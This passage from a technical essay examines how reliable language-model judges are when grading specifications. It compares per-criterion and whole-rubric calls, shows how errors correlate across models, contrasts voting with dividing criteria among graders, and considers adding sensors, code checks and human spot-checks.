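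Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its verdicts on the whole ruleset match its own verdicts from separate calls. Disagreement on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. This training makes the judge more consistent, but also teaches it to repeat any mistakes it makes in the separate calls. Requiring judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced disagreement for three judges and increased it for two, compared with simpler prompts.

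### What separate calls leave in place

Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading one criterion per call with grading the whole rubric in a single call, using data with human labels. Three inexpensive judges graded 5,003 combinations of a submission and a criterion both ways. The combinations came from nine datasets that include chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. The researchers then repeated the whole-rubric calls for about a tenth of the submissions.

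| Judge | Verdicts that differ between the two ways of asking | Verdicts that differ when the whole-rubric call is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

More than half of the differences are therefore about what a simple rerun would produce. Accuracy changed little, with a significant difference in only four of 27 comparisons. Whole-rubric grading raised accuracy by about 6 points for two judges on essays and lowered it by about 5 points for one judge on each of two other datasets. In the coding sessions studied by Peng and colleagues, by contrast, putting several criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score. Item length may explain this, since those sessions averaged almost 50,000 tokens, whereas the longest item in the seven datasets with graded levels had 1,114 words.

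Rao and Callison-Burch didn't calculate how errors on different criteria of one submission correlate in either mode. The nearest evidence is still Sunkavalli's essay study, where separate calls roughly halved the median halo.

A designer can estimate how much separate calls would help by running the joint prompt several times on each of a set of labelled items. Suppose the stove and cup verdicts are both wrong in 5% of replies, but both are wrong only 4% of the time when the stove verdict comes from one reply and the cup verdict from another reply about the same picture. The two replies share the picture but not the random draws, so the 4% estimates the average of $e_A(X)\,e_B(X)$. If independence predicts 1%, then one point of the four-point excess comes from slips within replies and three points come from hard pictures. Separate calls would leave about 4% double errors if the error rate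 on each atom stayed the same, but the results on rules in a list make that doubtful.

The remaining three points come from what the calls share, such as the image encoder or how polished the reply is. Separate calls also cost more, but not in proportion to the number of requests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's work, 4.9 times as many requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

### Different models, many of the same mistakes

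Using several models helps only if they are wrong about different items. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

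Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture, or were both more accurate. On the first leaderboard, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Choosing the most accurate models may therefore mean choosing models that make similar mistakes.

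These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't error correlations. With a yes-or-no atom, two wrong verdicts are always the same, so this measure would be 100% even for graders with independent errors. A third dataset in the study comes closer to measuring error correlation. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues correlated the gaps between the models' ratings and human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. But the ratings are subjective, so part of this correlation could reflect the human rater's own habits.

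Kohli used nine judges from seven model families, but their errors were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, according to a simulation that accounted for each judge's error rates and the difficulty of the items. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although finding the best judge requires labels.

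Using judges from different model families didn't help much. Phi averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers or adding randomness left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

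Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether language models share errors with Jev, a classifier made by TypeSafe that assigns a probability to each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong answer. The models did so in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer for other submissions with the same criterion and true label, so it already accounts for a model that is generally strict or lenient on a criterion. The observed rate was 96.8% when the language models graded whole rubrics, and 94.8% for higher-priced models from the same companies.

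Uncertain labels may explain part of this. On the six datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of the 72 confident errors. But uncertain labels can't explain a separate sample of 12 confident errors on chatbot replies about health, because the physicians who labelled them were unanimous in 11 cases. In that sample, the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected.

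A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result overall. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. On essays, they repeated its confident errors slightly less often than expected, but all 36 of their verdicts on those errors were still wrong, and 20 were further from the human score than the Decider's. Counting identical answers can therefore understate how often two graders fail on the same item. The Decider's training data also included examples labelled by a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is one way graders with different designs can acquire the same errors.

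Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately varied the model, although they studied agents' failures rather than grading errors. When two agents in sequence ran the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. The first agent's mistakes could have carried over to the second, but the association also appeared in two other setups, where the agents couldn't see each other's work.

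Changing one agent's model lowered the odds ratio in all three setups, by a factor of roughly 3 to 8. Using a model from another vendor didn't consistently lower it further. This comparison included only one replacement model from the same vendor and one from another, so it can't establish that vendors don't matter in general. The replacements also differed in ability, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a different model from the effect of a stronger or weaker one.

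For pictures, whether two models make the same errors may depend more on their image encoders than on their brands. If InstructBLIP replaced LLaVA-1.5, it would miss many of the same details, because both use CLIP.

### Voting on each atom, or dividing the atoms

Three graders can score a specification with three atoms in two ways. All three can grade every atom, with a majority vote on each, or each can grade a different atom. Voting is meant to correct errors on each atom. Dividing the atoms leaves the error rate on each one unchanged and is meant to keep the errors from coinciding.

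If grader 1 checks the stove and grader 2 checks the cup, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_{1S}\,p_{2C}+\mathrm{Cov}\big(e_{1S}(X),\,e_{2C}(X)\big),$$

where $e_{1S}(X)$ is grader 1's error probability on the stove for item $X$, $e_{2C}(X)$ is grader 2's on the cup, and $p_{1S}$ and $p_{2C}$ are their averages. Dividing the atoms helps if this covariance is smaller than the one for a single grader.

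To compare the two methods, suppose each grader is wrong about each atom in 10% of pictures. As before, each grader has a blind spot, the 5% of pictures where all its verdicts are wrong, and its other errors are scattered. Suppose also that 2% of pictures are in every grader's blind spot, and that the rest of each blind spot is independent of the others. The table shows the chance of a wrong result for the whole specification.

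| State of the kitchen | One grader | One grader per atom | Three graders vote on each atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three atoms fail | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Only one atom fails | 4.5% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| All three atoms hold | 19.2% | 24.1% | 6.7% |
| Verdicts needed | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Dividing the atoms among graders more than halves the missed violations when all three atoms fail, without requiring more verdicts. But it increases false alarms, because the same number of errors is spread over more pictures. It also misses more violations when only one atom fails, because a single grader in its blind spot would have wrongly rejected the other two atoms and so failed the kitchen anyway. If the blind spot instead makes a grader answer yes to everything, dividing the atoms makes almost no difference when only one atom fails (9.2% instead of 9.5%).

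Voting improves all three cases here because it corrects errors that only one grader makes. It helps more in this example than in Kohli's main test. The vote cuts the error rate on each atom from 10% to 3.9%, whereas Kohli's nine judges had an average error rate of 32% and their majority was still wrong 28% of the time. If one grader is much better than the others, voting can also give a worse result than using that grader alone.

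When all three atoms fail, the miss rate depends mainly on how much of the blind spot the graders share. If they share none of it, dividing the atoms among the graders lowers the miss rate to 0.1% and voting lowers it to 0.7%. If they share all of it, both methods leave the rate at 5.0%. Requiring every grader to accept every atom doesn't help with the shared part either, because every grader accepts all the failed atoms there.

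Three of the four studies of multiple models compare models on the same question, and the fourth compares agents on the same task, so none tests dividing the atoms among models. Their correlations probably overstate the covariance in the formula, because a criterion that is easy to misread can mislead two models that both grade it but is less likely to affect a model grading something else. A picture full of glare could still affect models grading different atoms. A direct test would have two graders check every atom on labelled items. It would then compare how often the same grader errs on both the stove and the cup with how often one grader errs on the stove and the other errs on the cup.

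Until such data exist for a particular set of graders, it seems best, based on the arithmetic, to use separate graders for atoms that tend to fail together. If a dead battery leaves the stove on and the cup on the floor, a single grader with a blind spot could miss both problems. Separate graders help little when two atoms almost never fail together, and they may add false alarms.

### Sensors, code and people

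A temperature sensor on the stove doesn't use the camera, so glare can't affect it. The sensor can help even if it is no more accurate than the vision-language model. Suppose both are wrong 10% of the time, but the sensor's errors don't depend on the picture. If the sensor grades the stove atom and one model grades the other two, the chance of missing all three violations falls from 5.0% to about 0.5%. The sensor makes little difference if only the cup is out of place.

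This calculation assumes independence, which needs checking for sensors too. For example, a power cut could stop both the sensor and the camera. A code check might also share errors with a language-model judge. Polished writing won't affect a program that searches a reply for a number followed by "mg", but the program will miss "half a gram", and the judge might miss it too. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programs written separately can fail on the same difficult inputs. None of the four studies measures how a model's grading errors correlate with those of a sensor or a code check, so the argument here rests on how these graders work.

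Kohli estimated that ten human labellers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three datasets with many human labels. This corresponds to a phi of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between the models. The comparison favours people, because the correct answer is whatever most of the labellers chose, so an error that most of them make isn't counted as an error. The estimates for people also cover only how their errors correlate with each other's, and Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better.

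The physicians who labelled the replies were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 confident errors about health, so any one of them would have caught the mistake, while another language model would usually have repeated it. A single human check would have been less reliable on most of the confident errors in the other datasets, because human raters disagreed with each other about them.

Human review can miss the errors that models share if people check only the items on which the models disagree, which is a common plan. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. Even if people corrected every error in those items, 29 errors would remain among the 319 unanimous verdicts. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none would remain. Checking only the verdicts with low confidence has the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated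 Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident.

People therefore also need to check a random sample of the items that every grader passed with confidence. Checking a tenth of them would catch only about a tenth of the missed violations, but it would show roughly how many remain.
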